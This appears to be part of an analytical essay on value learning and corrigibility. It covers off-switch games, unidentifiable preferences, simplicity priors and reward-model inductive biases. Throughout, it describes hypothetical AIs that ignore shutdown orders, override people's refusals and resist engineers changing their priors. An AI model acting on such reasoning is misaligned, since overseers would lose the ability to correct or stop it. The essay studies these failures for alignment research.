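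This can happen even if the accounts do not make exactly the same predictions. Suppose Nora would certainly refuse if she liked coffee but might approve if she were dependent, perhaps in a moment of clarity. If the two accounts are equally likely, asking is worth 30 (½ × 60) times the chance that she would approve if dependent. That exceeds the 10 from switching unasked only if the chance is more than one in three. If it is lower, the probability of dependence stays above 40 per cent even after she refuses, and the robot would still want to go ahead. Her refusal is then some evidence that she likes coffee, but too little for the robot to follow it.

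### Which uncertainty counts

Most human decisions fall somewhere between Harriet's, which depend entirely on what is good for her, and Nora's. Theorem 2 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covers the range between. It assumes that the robot's belief about U, the value of the act, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to defer is then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

As before, π(U) is the probability that the human lets the act go ahead when it is worth U. Its slope, π′, is how much that probability rises per unit of U, and E[π′] is the average slope over the values the robot thinks U might have. C is a correction, meaning that the human overrides the robot's best guess, either by stopping the act when μ is positive or by letting it through when μ is negative.

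The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the expected loss from deferring if her decision had nothing to do with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to lightning. If a robot expects to do 10 units of good, but there is a 30 per cent chance that lightning will cut its power first, its expected loss is 3 units.

The first term is what the robot gains because her decision does depend on U. It comes from an identity for normal distributions,

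E[U · π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]

The left-hand side is the expected value of waiting. If approval were unrelated to U, this value would be just μE[π], so σ²E[π′] measures how much she tends to approve the better acts and stop the worse ones. Subtracting the larger of μ and 0, which is the value of the robot's better alternative to waiting, gives the theorem.

If E[π′] is negative, meaning that she is, on average, more likely to stop an act the better it is, deferring is always worse than not deferring. For a noisily rational person, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β, where a larger β means noisier decisions. The quantity π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to approve and to refuse, and it shrinks towards zero as one answer becomes certain. A robot that can predict her answer therefore has little reason to wait for it, even if she always answers sensibly.

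For a rational person and a robot with μ = 10 and σ = 30, the first term is about 11.3 and the second about 3.7, so Δ is about 7.6. The theorem assumes that the person's decision responds to the whole of U, so the formula does not show that a large σ² will keep the robot deferential regardless of what it is unsure about.

An extension that is not in the paper removes this assumption. Let U = X + Y, where her decisions track X but not Y, and let X and Y be independent. If the act is booking an expensive hotel for Harriet, X might be how well the hotel suits her taste and budget. Y might be the good or harm of giving her more luxury, if the robot can't tell whether luxury is a pleasure to her or a compulsion she would be better off without. Since her approval now depends on X alone, waiting is worth

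E[π(X) · (X + Y)] = E[π(X) · X] + E[π(X)] · E[Y]

Applying the same identity to the first term on the right, and again subtracting the better of μ and 0, gives

Δ = σ_X² E[π′(X)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here σ_X² is the variance of X, and μ is the mean of X and Y together. Y contributes only its mean, as part of μ, and its variance drops out, as we would expect of a learner that replaces uncertainty it can't resolve with an average. The result requires X to be normally distributed, but Y can have any distribution with a finite mean.

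The next table shows what happens as the robot learns about X while its uncertainty about Y stays the same. X has a mean of 10, Y has a mean of 0, and Harriet approves whenever X is positive.

| Standard deviation of X | Standard deviation of Y | Standard deviation of U | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 50 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 40 | 41 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The robot's overall uncertainty falls by only a fifth, but its incentive to defer disappears. Raising the standard deviation of Y to 4,000 would not change any figure in the last column.

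Δ can also be negative. If the robot knows that X is −5, and therefore that Harriet will refuse, but gives Y a mean of 15, it expects the booking to be worth 10 to her. It loses all of that expected value by letting her decide. Nora's robot also loses expected value by deferring at even odds, when it knows that she will refuse decaf and its prior outweighs her refusal.

X and Y may not be independent. Perhaps people who have a compulsion for luxury also tend to be careless about price, in which case Harriet's decision is evidence about Y. If X and Y are jointly normal, the formula still holds with the covariance of X and U in place of σ_X², and a positive correlation between X and Y strengthens the incentive to defer. But the robot never observes Y, so it can't check that the correlation exists, and the extra deference would depend on another assumption in its prior.

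A robot that knew exactly what Harriet values could still have a reason to ask her, if she knew something about the world that it did not. For example, she might have heard that the hotel is next to a building site. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this kind of case in a footnote. Such knowledge belongs in X because it affects her decision, and it supports deference as long as the robot lacks it.

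### A dilemma for designers

Yudkowsky argued that it would not solve the problem of fully updated deference to design an AI to believe that it could never tell from observation which candidate reward function was correct. Such a design might look like a solution because an AI that can't finish learning might never stop needing people.

In his example, an AI left with two candidate functions, U2 and U3, has a reason to shut down because people would aim at whichever one is correct. But if people would therefore behave differently in the two cases, the AI can learn which function is correct by watching them. It can then pursue that function itself, so it again defers only until it has learned enough.

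Now suppose that people behave in the same way in both cases and achieve the same outcome, h. The AI can no longer learn anything from them, and shutting down beats pursuing the best compromise, c, only if

½ · U2(c) + ½ · U3(c) < ½ · U2(h) + ½ · U3(h)

This can't be true if the AI can itself bring about h, because c is by definition the outcome with the highest average among those it can reach. If people would score 70 on both functions by doing the same thing, the AI can score at least 70 by doing it for them. Yudkowsky said, more loosely, that the AI could probably find something even better.

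The argument doesn't cover cases where people can achieve something that the AI can't achieve for them. For instance, people may value making their own choices, and an AI can't provide that by choosing for them. An AI that was sure they valued this would have a reason to leave some decisions to them, but that reason would come from what it knew about their values, and making it less certain about their other values wouldn't strengthen the reason.

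In the last case Yudkowsky considered, people's behaviour has no connection with the correct function, so the AI never has a reason to defer to them. Once it has gathered all the evidence it can, it behaves as though its designers had given it the average of the remaining candidate functions as a fixed objective.

In the exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell accepts that an AI that cannot gain further information could maximise the mean. He adds that an AI can in general learn more, and so will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky expects that, for any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, the mean will be so far from real human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. The two therefore agree about what the AI does once it can learn nothing more. Unidentifiable values make Russell's exception important because they leave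 some questions that no evidence can settle, even for a learner with unlimited time.

Yudkowsky thought that a way out might require an AI that regards its own conclusions as flawed, however carefully it reaches them. He compared this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people's choices very accurately, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Similarly, an AI might accept shutdown because it expected any other decision it made to be mistaken. The difficulty is explaining why it would not simply correct for its flaws and trust the result. Yudkowsky offered the comparison as a direction for research and had no design for such an AI.

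### Knowing what to do without knowing the values

In an online discussion, Rohin Shah remarked that being uncertain about people's preferences is a bit different from finding a single true reward function. Michael Cohen, who had proposed a way to apply inverse reinforcement learning in general environments, replied that being uncertain about a reward function still means believing that one of them is correct. He added that when values are unidentifiable, a Bayesian learner will never become certain which one it is, even in the limit. Shah answered that he had meant the contrast between acting while unsure of the reward function and acting on a known one, as in the off-switch game. He agreed with Cohen about unidentifiable values, but asked why a learner that is certain of the policy would also need to be certain of the reward function. Cohen said that perhaps they didn't disagree, and did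 not pursue the point.

The answer to Shah's question depends on how the learner became certain of its policy. The same policy may be best under every reward function that the learner still considers possible. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a short proof about this case. A learner's regret is the amount by which its policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. Regret can't be negative, so a policy with an expected regret of zero must have zero regret under every reward function still considered possible. The policy that is best for the average reward function is then best for all of them. A robot is in this position if it is unsure only whether Nora drinks coffee for the taste or for the alertness, and she loses nothing if it never finds out.

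The learner can be just as certain of its policy when the candidates disagree. At even odds, Nora's robot knows that it should switch her to decaf, because switching has an expected value of 10, keeping coffee has an expected value of 0, and no evidence will change either number. Its expected regret is still 20, since there is an even chance that the switch leaves her 40 worse off. If it had started with a 30 per cent probability that switching was better for her, it would have been equally certain that it should keep buying coffee.

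## What settles the choice between values that fit the same behaviour?

When two accounts of a person predict exactly the same behaviour, observing that behaviour doesn't change a learner's odds between them, so whatever set those odds also settles how the learner acts. *Inductive bias* is the general name for anything that makes a learner prefer one explanation to another that fits the data equally well. In a Bayesian learner it is the prior, while in other learners it can be a rule for choosing among solutions or a side effect of the training method.

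The learner can't avoid the problem by choosing a policy that is safe under every candidate. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that if nothing narrows the candidates down, any policy has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function. So the learner needs a reason to favour some candidates over others, and the natural one to try is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true.

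### Preferring the shorter description

The standard way to make Occam's razor precise is to measure an object's *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. A *simplicity prior* gives each candidate a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the probability. A physicist can therefore dismiss the invisible angels, because they make the program longer without adding anything to its predictions.

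The prior would certainly give an answer for Nora. Her robot will switch her to decaf if it puts the chance that she is dependent on coffee above 40 per cent. If the two accounts of her have equally long programs, the chance is 50 per cent and she gets decaf. If the account in which she is dependent needs one more bit, the chance falls to 33 per cent and she keeps her coffee. That account probably does need a longer program, because its planner also has to reverse the sign of the coffee term. With ten extra bits, the odds against dependence would be 1,024 to 1. But the prior would give the same odds for every coffee drinker, smoker and gambler, including those who really are dependent.

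Armstrong and Mindermann show that the trouble goes deeper, because neither account of Nora is likely to be among the simplest. They describe three *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy at all:

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs her actual policy, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | Nothing matters to her, and she acts as she does regardless |
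| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she would do in that situation, 0 for anything else | All she values is doing exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

To see why these pairs are so simple, take any pair (p, R) that fits her behaviour. Applying p to R gives her policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with one short added instruction. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner ignores its input and returns the policy. The greedy pair needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair needs two minus signs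 on top of that. So for every pair that fits,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the cost of the added instructions. Since this holds even for the simplest pair that fits, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an informal version of the proof and describes the complexity as shifting between the planner and the reward function. The indifferent pair has it all in the planner and the greedy pair has it all in the reward function, but the total doesn't go up.

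For a similar reason, simplicity gives little help in telling a person's values from their exact opposite. Suppose (p, R) is an account of Nora that most people would accept as sensible. The reversed pair (−p, −R) fits her behaviour equally well and takes only two more minus signs to write down. Reversing it again restores the original, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other.

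Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and the indifferent pair is still among the simplest because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow hybrids, such as one that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

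### How much of this is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results only for programming languages they call *c-reasonable*, meaning that none of the constructions above lengthens a pair by more than c bits. Given this definition, the proofs take a few lines. The argument depends mostly on the claim that ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c, which is plausible because negation takes a minus sign and finding the best action takes a short loop.

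This isn't true of every language, however. Someone could design one in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible account of Nora and every other account takes pages. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, but the constant can be as large as you like. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question. A simplicity prior therefore depends on a choice of language, which Nora's behaviour can't settle either.

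Even a small c can matter. Five bits is tiny compared with the length of a program for everything a person would ever do, but it corresponds to odds of 32 to 1. If the sensible pair were 32 times as probable as its reversal, and these were the only candidates, the weighted average of R and −R would be about 0.94R. A learner that acted on this average would choose the same actions as one that acted on R. The result about opposite values therefore shows that the outcome could depend on a few bits of notation, but it does not by itself show that the learner would go wrong.

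The degenerate pairs would be a bigger problem if sensible accounts were far more complex than those pairs. With 1,000 extra bits of complexity, a sensible account would have almost no probability. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, but their supporting arguments are informal. They note that anyone who could define "sensible" formally would probably have solved the problem already.

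One of their arguments is that describing a bias takes a lot of detail. For example, *anchoring* is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. In experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is for her, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

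They also argue that much of this detail depends on who is judging, so it isn't in the behaviour. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same conduct. People disagree about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for one side. Even the order of the questions can affect how people assess their own values. An account of Nora would therefore include information about the person who wrote it, which makes it longer than a description of her behaviour alone. Finally, they point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for inferring values from behaviour.

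A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper called this step a strong assumption that they had not justified, and worried that the constants might be large. The reviewer still expected the central claim to hold, and raised the paper's score after reading the pair's reply.

The conjecture could be false. Perhaps the brain contains something like a reward function and a planner, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by running the planner on the reward function. A sensible account would then be about as short as a description of the behaviour, as the degenerate pairs are. The learner would still need something besides simplicity to pick out the sensible account.

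### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the learner normative assumptions, which are premises about values and errors that behaviour can't supply. As evidence that this can work, they note that people already rely on shared assumptions when they agree about what others want. People agree only partly, as the studies of Americans and Indians show, and their agreement is not evidence that the shared assumptions are correct. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

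Armstrong uses a toy model to show what such an assumption contributes. A customer bids for chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. The auctioneer describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour", and before each sale mentions a random number, either 60 or 0. The customer bids €50 for milk chocolate after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, the bids are €40 and €20.

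The obvious reading is that the customer values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and that anchoring moves each bid by €10. But the customer might instead value dark at €40 and milk at €30, and be swayed by words, so that "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" takes €10 off. Or the €10 attributed to anchoring might not be a bias at all, because the customer might enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard. Six accounts produce exactly the same bids:

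| Biases | What the customer values | Better gift, if unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Milk chocolate | Milk |
| None | Milk chocolate, and naming prices close to a number just heard | Milk |
| Anchoring and swayed by words | Dark chocolate | Dark |
| Swayed by words | Dark chocolate, and naming prices close to a number just heard | Dark |
| Anchoring | Dark chocolate, and pleasant descriptions | Dark |
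| None | Dark chocolate, pleasant descriptions, and naming prices close to a number just heard | Dark |

Picking one of the six accounts takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids do not contain. If a designer tells the learner that people don't value naming prices close to a number they have just heard, that rules out three accounts and so supplies one bit. If the designer adds that descriptions neither please people nor sway their bids, only the obvious reading is left. The learner can then work out what to give the customer without seeing any new bids. If either assumption is wrong, it may reach a wrong answer with just as much confidence.

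An experiment would not settle the choice without further assumptions. Suppose we let the customer choose which number the auctioneer mentions. A customer who enjoyed matching the number would presumably choose 0, to get that enjoyment at the lowest price, while one who was only biased by anchoring might pick at random, believing the number to be irrelevant. But even if the customer picks at random, we can keep the enjoyment explanation by adding another term to the reward function, such as a liking for picking at random when asked. That term seems contrived to us because we already assume that people want money, are fairly good at getting it, and have no such liking. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, but a learner would not get them from observation alone.

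### How practical methods break the tie

Every practical method for inferring rewards has to return an answer, so it includes some rule for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. People who use the method may never think of that rule as an assumption about anyone's values.

The earliest methods of inverse reinforcement learning used the *maximum margin*, choosing the reward function under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Scaling up the rewards increases any margin, so they need limits, say −10 and 10. For the woman who walks straight to work instead of turning off through the park, the margin is then largest when going straight earns 10, and turning into the park and walking out at the far end each earn −10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −10 − 0.9 × 10 = −19, so going straight wins by 29. These rewards imply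 that she detests the park, though she has shown only that she prefers the direct route, perhaps by very little.

*Maximum entropy* methods have mostly replaced these. They select the most random pattern of behaviour that matches certain features of what the person did, which amounts to assuming that she is noisily rational. They therefore treat any habit as a preference. If Nora drinks coffee 99 times out of 100 and decaf once, and nothing later depends on her choice, the method assigns coffee a value ln(99), or about 4.6, higher than decaf's.

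That still leaves the level of the rewards open, and a *normalisation* fixes it by convention. The analyst might set decaf to 0, which makes coffee 4.6, or coffee to 0, which makes decaf −4.6. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a wider range of conventions, which fix the average reward in each state under some reference policy. They suggest using knowledge of the subject to choose one, for example by giving an "outside option" a reward of 0 where that seems reasonable. The convention makes no difference to predictions of what Nora will choose, but it would matter to an AI that could decide whether she faced the choice at all. If decaf is set to 0, a visit to the coffee counter is worth about 4.6 to her when she buys coffee, so the AI has a reason to arrange more visits. If coffee is set to 0 instead, no visit can be worth more than 0 to her, and the AI has a reason to keep her away.

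Training a neural network can break ties without any explicit rule. Many settings of the network's weights may fit the training data perfectly, and the training process determines which one the network ends up with. The usual process is gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, analyse a simplified case in which training adjusts only the final layer of a network that scores text. In that case, gradient descent moves the layer towards a maximum-margin solution, even though the training objective doesn't require one.

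### Reward models that agree in training and diverge later

Razin and colleagues were studying *reward models*, the networks that developers use to teach language models what people like. A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score, r. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, usually on the assumption that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

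1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This is noisy rationality applied to two options. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, many reward functions explain the same comparisons, however many comparisons there are, and the comparisons don't determine what amount to add to the scores of all the answers to a given prompt. That amount doesn't matter when a model only has to choose among answers to the same prompt. The experiments below concern the more practical question of how reward models score answers unlike those they trained on.

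Razin and colleagues compared two designs that can share the same language model, training data and objective. An *explicit* reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An *implicit* one uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer's exact words, relative to the probability before training. In a controlled test, both learned to prefer answers agreeing with a statement to answers disagreeing with it, using four hand-written answers of each kind. The researchers then paraphrased the answers. They also trained both designs on larger sets of maths solutions and general chat. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each design ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50:

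| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and disagreement | The original answers | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement and disagreement | Paraphrases of them | 100 | 2 |
| Maths | New examples from the same set | 97 | 97 |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 99 | 52 |
| General chat | New examples from the same set | 75 | 65 |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62 | 72 |

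On the paraphrases, the implicit models almost always ranked disagreement above agreement, the reverse of what they had learned. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how the design ties rewards to particular words. Raising the score of one answer can lower the score of another that means the same, because all answers share a fixed total probability. The last row shows that the explicit design isn't always better. But in the agreement test, both designs fitted the original answers perfectly, so only their inductive biases can explain why they ranked the paraphrases in opposite orders.

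The language model that a reward model starts from is another source of bias. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. They had the models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, before anyone had trained them on human preferences.

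This bias behaved much like a prior. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then stopped closing about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, overcoming most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another team's Llama and Gemma models differed strikingly after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

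Chance also affects the choice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring layers on top of one shared network, using about 50,000 comparisons. When the ten scored the same benchmark answers, the variance of their scores averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. They also disagreed about how much better one answer was than another, so their scores did not differ merely by a constant. Longer training might have reduced this disagreement, since the layers trained together for only half a pass through the data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports less variation between complete reward models that differed only in their random seed. Across five seeds, their benchmark scores varied by about 0.011 overall, but by 0.072 on subtle differences in preference, where the data give the least guidance.

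Inductive bias can also be highly systematic. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained neural networks to steer through mazes to a particular object, such as a red cross. Because the maze contained nothing else, a network could succeed equally well by heading for red things or for crosses. They then gave 108 of these networks choices between pairs of objects, most of which the networks had never seen in training. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of two objects a network would choose more often in about 90 per cent of pairs held back for testing. Shape generally influenced their choices more than colour did, although nothing in the training favoured it.

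Some networks were trained on two goals in succession. When the goals shared a colour or a shape, swapping their order could change the network's final preferences considerably. A Bayesian learner would reach the same posterior whichever order the evidence came in. These networks were acquiring their own goals, not inferring a person's, but a value learner built from similar networks might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence depending on its order.

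In all these experiments, the training data were finite, and more data could have settled many of the disagreements. With a few paraphrases in the training set, Razin and colleagues' two designs would have differed during training. But no further observation of Nora would show whether she likes coffee or depends on it. Comparing reward models would not reveal that kind of ambiguity either. If raters consistently preferred flattering answers, every model trained on the usual assumption would tend to treat flattery as something the raters value. Even complete agreement among the models would not show whether that preference was a mistake.

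## Can human correction reach the assumption that settled the matter?

Nora's robot, starting from even odds that she likes coffee or depends on it, plans to switch her to decaf. Suppose it has misjudged her and she wants to correct it. She could refuse the decaf, order the robot to stop, or explain that it has the wrong idea about coffee drinkers. She could also ask the manufacturer to send an engineer to replace the even odds with lower odds of dependence. People would call any of these a correction. The first three give the robot *evidence*, which it interprets using the prior it already has, while the engineer's visit is a *modification* because it changes the prior itself.

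Nora can't change the odds between the two accounts of her by arguing, because both predict everything she will say, including anything she says about the odds. If she complains that the designers set the probability of dependence too high, a woman who likes coffee and a dependent woman would both make that complaint.

Making the robot unsure of its prior doesn't help either. Suppose the designers can't decide between a prior that puts the probability of dependence at 20 per cent and one that puts it at 80, so they have the robot give each prior an even chance. The robot's overall probability of dependence is then 50 per cent. It can't learn which prior is better, because Nora behaves the same way whether or not she is dependent.

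A reader made a similar point in a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave about the assumptions behind the off-switch game. The reader thought an assistance game gives people only "object-level corrigibility", meaning that they can correct the AI's beliefs about its objective. The reader also wanted people to be able to correct the rules by which the AI forms those beliefs, and the rules behind those rules, but thought nobody yet had the mathematics to express this.

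### Explaining an objection away

A learner can dismiss what people tell it even when the accounts it is considering make different predictions. In another comment on the post, Gleave imagines an AI that is sure its user's favourite ice cream is vanilla. If the user begs for chocolate, the AI may stay sure, because it may attribute the request to a bias against admitting to such a plain taste.

Suppose the AI starts out 99 per cent sure that a customer prefers vanilla, and assumes that anyone who prefers chocolate will ask for it. If it thinks vanilla lovers ask for chocolate only once in a thousand times, one request lowers its confidence in vanilla to 9 per cent. If it thinks embarrassment makes them do so nine times in ten, the same request leaves it 98.9 per cent sure. A second request may not lower its confidence any further, because the AI can attribute both requests to the same embarrassment.

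Even a learner that trusts people completely may learn little from their actions if those actions suit more than one goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this an inference ceiling. Suppose Harriet wants either a quiet hotel room or a cheap one, and Robbie, her robot, thinks the two equally likely. The quiet rooms are all at the back, while the cheap ones are split evenly between the back and the basement. When she asks for a room at the back, Robbie's confidence that she wants quiet rises to two thirds. It would rise no further even if Robbie were certain that she always chose rationally, because half of the people who wanted a cheap room would have made the same request. Harriet can get past the ceiling by saying that she wants quiet. Nora can't do anything similar, because both accounts of her predict the same words.

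### How reliable does the human have to be?

Neth's version of the off-switch game quantifies how much a robot can doubt people's answers and still defer to them. The second hotel's value to Harriet could be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it outright was worth 40, and asking her first was worth slightly more if her answer was reliable enough. Let ε be the probability that she gives the wrong answer, which is the same whether or not the hotel would suit her.

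There is a 90 per cent chance that the hotel is good for her, with an average value of 45, so her approving the good hotels contributes 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if she never errs. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is bad, with an average value of −5, so approving all the bad ones would cost 0.5. Deferring is therefore worth

40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε

This drops below 40 when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

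At an error rate of 2 per cent, Harriet's refusal raises Robbie's estimate of the probability that she doesn't want the hotel to 84 per cent. But if she doesn't want it, booking leaves her worse off by 5 on average, and if she does, it leaves her better off by 45. Booking against her stated wishes therefore still has an expected value of about 2.8.

The 1.2 per cent isn't a fact about Harriet. It comes from Robbie's prior, and other priors give very different limits:

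| Robbie's range for the value | Book outright | Ask first, if she never errs | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

If Harriet misspeaks one time in a hundred, a robot with either of the first two priors will ask her, but a robot with the third won't. Neth notes that for any error rate above zero, some prior is confident enough to make the robot act without asking.

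The off-switch game was appealing partly because designers would not have to specify human values correctly, since a robot that had them wrong would still defer. Neth replies that specifying the correct prior over values is presumably just as hard. When people's answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on that prior, so designers have to get the prior right.

A referee objected that a robot should not always defer when it suspects it is being misled. Neth agrees that the robot's reasoning looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable, but with a strange prior, the same reasoning can have terrible results. Neth imagines a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve on balance, and doubts that their answers are reliable, it carries out the plan without asking.

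The error rate is also an assumption. Robbie can't measure how often Harriet's answers misrepresent what she wants without some other way to find out what she wants. Designers could set the rate to zero, but Neth doubts this would be practical. An AI that thought people never sent misleading signals would be badly handicapped in many tasks, such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal.

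### A sign error

Neth's Robbie has a correct model of the situation and defers too little because it is confident. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined cases where a programmer has made a mistake in the model.

In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky act worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has the correct formula nine times in ten. One time in ten, someone has typed a plus instead of the minus, and the robot believes the risky act is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky act whatever the human recommends.

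The disaster happens when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which is 5 per cent of the time. A disaster lowers the payoff by 50, so this possibility reduces the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever strategy she follows.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the robot has started the risky act. The faulty robot ignores the order. It assumes that the human recommends the best act more than 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random. Under its formula, shutting down is never the best act, so it treats the order as one of her random picks. A random pick is equally likely whether θ is 0 or 1, so the robot learns nothing about θ from the order.

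The robot in this example is uncertain about θ, defers to information about θ and updates correctly. The off-switch game theorems assume that the robot starts with the right probabilities, so they don't protect the human here. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem as a wrong sign, and concludes that the theorems can't replace a working shutdown button.

A sign error is at least detectable, because the robot receives a shutdown order that it had given less than a 1 per cent chance. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed using such surprises as a warning. Their robot follows people's suggestions for a trial period while checking how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers permanently. Carey found that a faulty robot could pass this test. Suppose a person keeps choosing a good act over a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as the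 same act. The robot predicts every choice correctly, and after the trial it performs the bad act for ever.

Nora's robot would also pass a check of its predictions, because it predicted every refusal, yet it would start switching her to decaf when the trial ended. Such a check can only expose errors about what a person does, so it would not detect a model that is wrong only about which of those actions are mistakes.

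### Changing the learner from outside

Carey's most successful fix is for the designers to hard-code the robot to shut down when told to, whatever it concludes from the order. The human can then recommend the safe act first and order a shutdown if the robot goes the wrong way. She gets 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, for an expected value of 0.9.

The fix fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which the shutdown order doesn't work. A faulty robot expects to lose a good deal if it has to obey the order, so it takes that route. The expected loss is then 2.5 again.

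Yudkowsky argues in an Arbital article that, by default, an AI has the same reason to resist a new prior as an AI with a fixed goal has to resist a new goal. He uses T for the reward function that the AI would end up maximising after taking in all the evidence it could get. If people replace its prior with one that leads to a different reward function, the modified AI will pursue that function instead, and the outcome will probably score worse on T.

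At a 50 per cent probability of dependence, Nora's robot expects switching her to decaf to be worth 10 to her. If the engineer lowers the probability to 30 per cent, the modified robot will leave her coffee alone, which the unmodified robot values at 0. The unmodified robot therefore expects the engineer's visit to leave Nora 10 worse off. It would not object if the engineer raised the probability to 60 per cent, because it would still switch her to decaf. It resists only changes that move the probability across the break-even point of 40 per cent, which are the only changes that would affect Nora.

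A robot that started at 30 per cent would likewise resist being moved to 50, because it calculates that the switch would then leave her 10 worse off. The robot has an incentive to protect whatever prior it has, good or bad.

This argument works only if the robot judges the proposed change by its current prior and foresees how it would act afterwards. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves a related result, that an agent which evaluates changes to its utility function in this way will not choose to make them. That proof is about self-modification. To resist other people, an agent also needs the means to do so, and it must lose less by resisting than it gains. Yudkowsky notes that an AI may not resist if it would lose more in a fight than the disagreement is worth. If keeping the engineer out would upset Nora by more than 10, her robot should open the door.

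The argument also assumes that the robot learns nothing new from the engineer's visit. A robot that thought the engineer knew something about Nora would treat the visit as evidence and might revise its conclusion. Here the engineer has no extra facts about her behaviour but disagrees with the robot about what counts as a craving. The robot has no reason to prefer the engineer's view unless someone built that preference in.

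Designers might therefore try to build an AI that is indifferent to changes in its values. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes such an agent. It fully pursues one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and it gains nothing by preventing or encouraging the change. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to this agent, at least for the kinds of change that its designers programmed it to accept.

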